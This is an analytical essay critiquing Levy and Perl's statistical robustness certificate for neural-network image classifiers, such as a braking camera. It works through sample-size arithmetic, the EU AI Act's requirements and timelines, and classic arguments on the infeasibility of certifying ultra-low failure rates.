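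Levy and Perl's certificate fits the European Commission's *Article 15* less well. The article requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and it requires their safeguards to address adversarial examples where appropriate. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude attackers, so their certificate could support the claim about faults but not the one about attacks. The article also tells the Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods. To help with this, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the Act's legal terms with machine-learning research.

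None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards would be a natural place for a numerical limit, because a system that conforms to them counts as complying with the Act. By October 2026 only the one on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

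### The braking system

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a camera network that tells a car when to brake for a pedestrian. They divide the total allowed risk among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs:

Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ ≤ θ,

where wᵢ is the exposure to condition i and Pᵢ is the failure rate under that condition.

The example contains no measurements. Levy and Perl test no network and report no failure rate, so their remark that it validates the method under realistic industrial conditions is unfounded. They are better justified in calling it a proof of concept and leaving the real test to future work.

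The procedure also samples only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. A network that misses one pedestrian in twenty on a clear day could therefore pass, as long as noise never made it miss any of the others.

Articles 9 and 15 also would not apply directly to this system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists EU vehicle-approval rules, and under the amended text in the site's *Article 2*, high-risk AI in products covered by that part of the annex is subject to only a few provisions of the Act, which don't include these two articles. Their requirements can still affect cars indirectly, because under amendments in the site's *AI Act Documents*, rule-makers must take those requirements into account in sector legislation.

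### One failure in a billion hours

For θ, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance. It does, but the answer is hopeless. For a margin of 10^−9 at 99% confidence, the sample size is

ln(100) / ( 2 · (10^−9)² ) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18.

At 0.003 seconds per query, this takes about 220 million years. A run without failures supports the same limit with 4.6 billion queries, which take 160 days on one machine or one day on 160 machines. Hoeffding's inequality would rule out every system at this limit. Levy and Perl mention that it is conservative and might make developers abandon systems that are safe enough.

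In gRoMA, the sample size is the number of images, because the inequality applies to the average over images. With 100 images and scores that can range from 0 to 1, the margin is 15 percentage points, about 150 million times the limit.

The units don't match either. Levy and Perl set θ per hour of operation and then compare it with P, a failure rate per perturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misread image counted as a failure, a rate of 10^−9 per image would mean one failure about every 9,300 hours, and meeting the hourly limit would require 9.3 × 10^−15 per image.

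That is too pessimistic for a real car, which wouldn't normally fail to brake because of one bad image. Suppose the system fails only when three images in a row are wrong, and errors in successive images are independent. The allowed rate per image is then about 2.1 × 10^−5, because its cube times 108,000 is 10^−9. The required test shrinks enormously:

| What the test has to show at 99% confidence | Queries | Time at 0.003 seconds each |
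|---|---|---|
| At most 10^−9 per image, by Hoeffding's inequality | 2.3 × 10^18 | 220 million years |
| At most 10^−9 per image, by a run without failures | 4.6 billion | 160 days |
| At most 10^−9 per hour, if one wrong image is a failure | 5 × 10^14 | 47,000 years |
| At most 10^−9 per hour, if it takes three independent errors in a row | 220,000 | 11 minutes |

The last row holds only if errors on successive images are independent, which is very unlikely here. The images show the same pedestrian through the same scratched lens, so if the classifier gets one wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too.

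This argument arose in software engineering long before anyone proposed to certify neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing software to aviation's limit on failure rates would take far too long. The usual alternative was to run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli rejected this too, because no feasible experiment could confirm that assumption at such low failure rates. The three-images rule also relies on an independence assumption that no feasible experiment could confirm.

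Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but asked more broadly what any evidence could establish. They reasoned that someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing can give it about even odds of surviving another t hours. They found that adding evidence of a good development process or experience with similar systems still fell far short of establishing ultra-high dependability.

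Image classifiers are easier to test than the software of 1993 in one respect. A query takes milliseconds, so a tester can run billions of them without waiting for billions of hours of operation. Random noise can be generated that quickly, but new photographs cannot. To show that P is below 10^−9 for the whole classifier, the 4.6 billion queries must use independently drawn photographs, and one camera at 30 images a second would need almost five years to take that many. Most of those would be near-duplicates of the image before, so the independent sample would be far smaller.

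Aviation is also a much weaker precedent for verifying a numerical limit by sampling than for choosing one publicly. The industry sets a limit of 10^−9 for critical functions, but its software standard, DO-178, mainly prescribes a traceable development process.

### New conditions, new versions and attackers

A certificate for the whole classifier depends on the mix of inputs in service, which can change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose a camera fails on 0.01% of images in clear weather and 1% in snow. If it snows 1% of the time, P is about 0.02%. If it snows 20% of the time, P is about 0.21%, about ten times as high. The tester can calculate this with Levy and Perl's weighted sum, without new queries, provided the report lists the failure rate for each condition separately.

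Untested conditions are harder to deal with. If the new input distribution differs from the old one by a total variation distance of Λ, P can rise by as much as Λ. A certificate for 10^−9 no longer holds if one image in a million comes from an untested condition in which the classifier usually fails. Levy and Perl accept that a material shift invalidates the certificate, and suggest a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and stops the car safely. That is good engineering, but the monitor can also fail, and someone would have to measure how often.

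A new version of the classifier needs a new test, because a black-box tester can't tell how much the update changed. Levy and Perl would run this test with the same θ and perturbation domain. A developer who keeps submitting versions just above the limit will eventually get one through by chance, so the authority would have to make developers register every attempt and divide α among the attempts.

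Levy and Perl limit their certificate to failures that arise by chance, so the authority would need separate evidence about deliberate attacks, such as a sticker designed to fool a braking camera when placed on a road sign.
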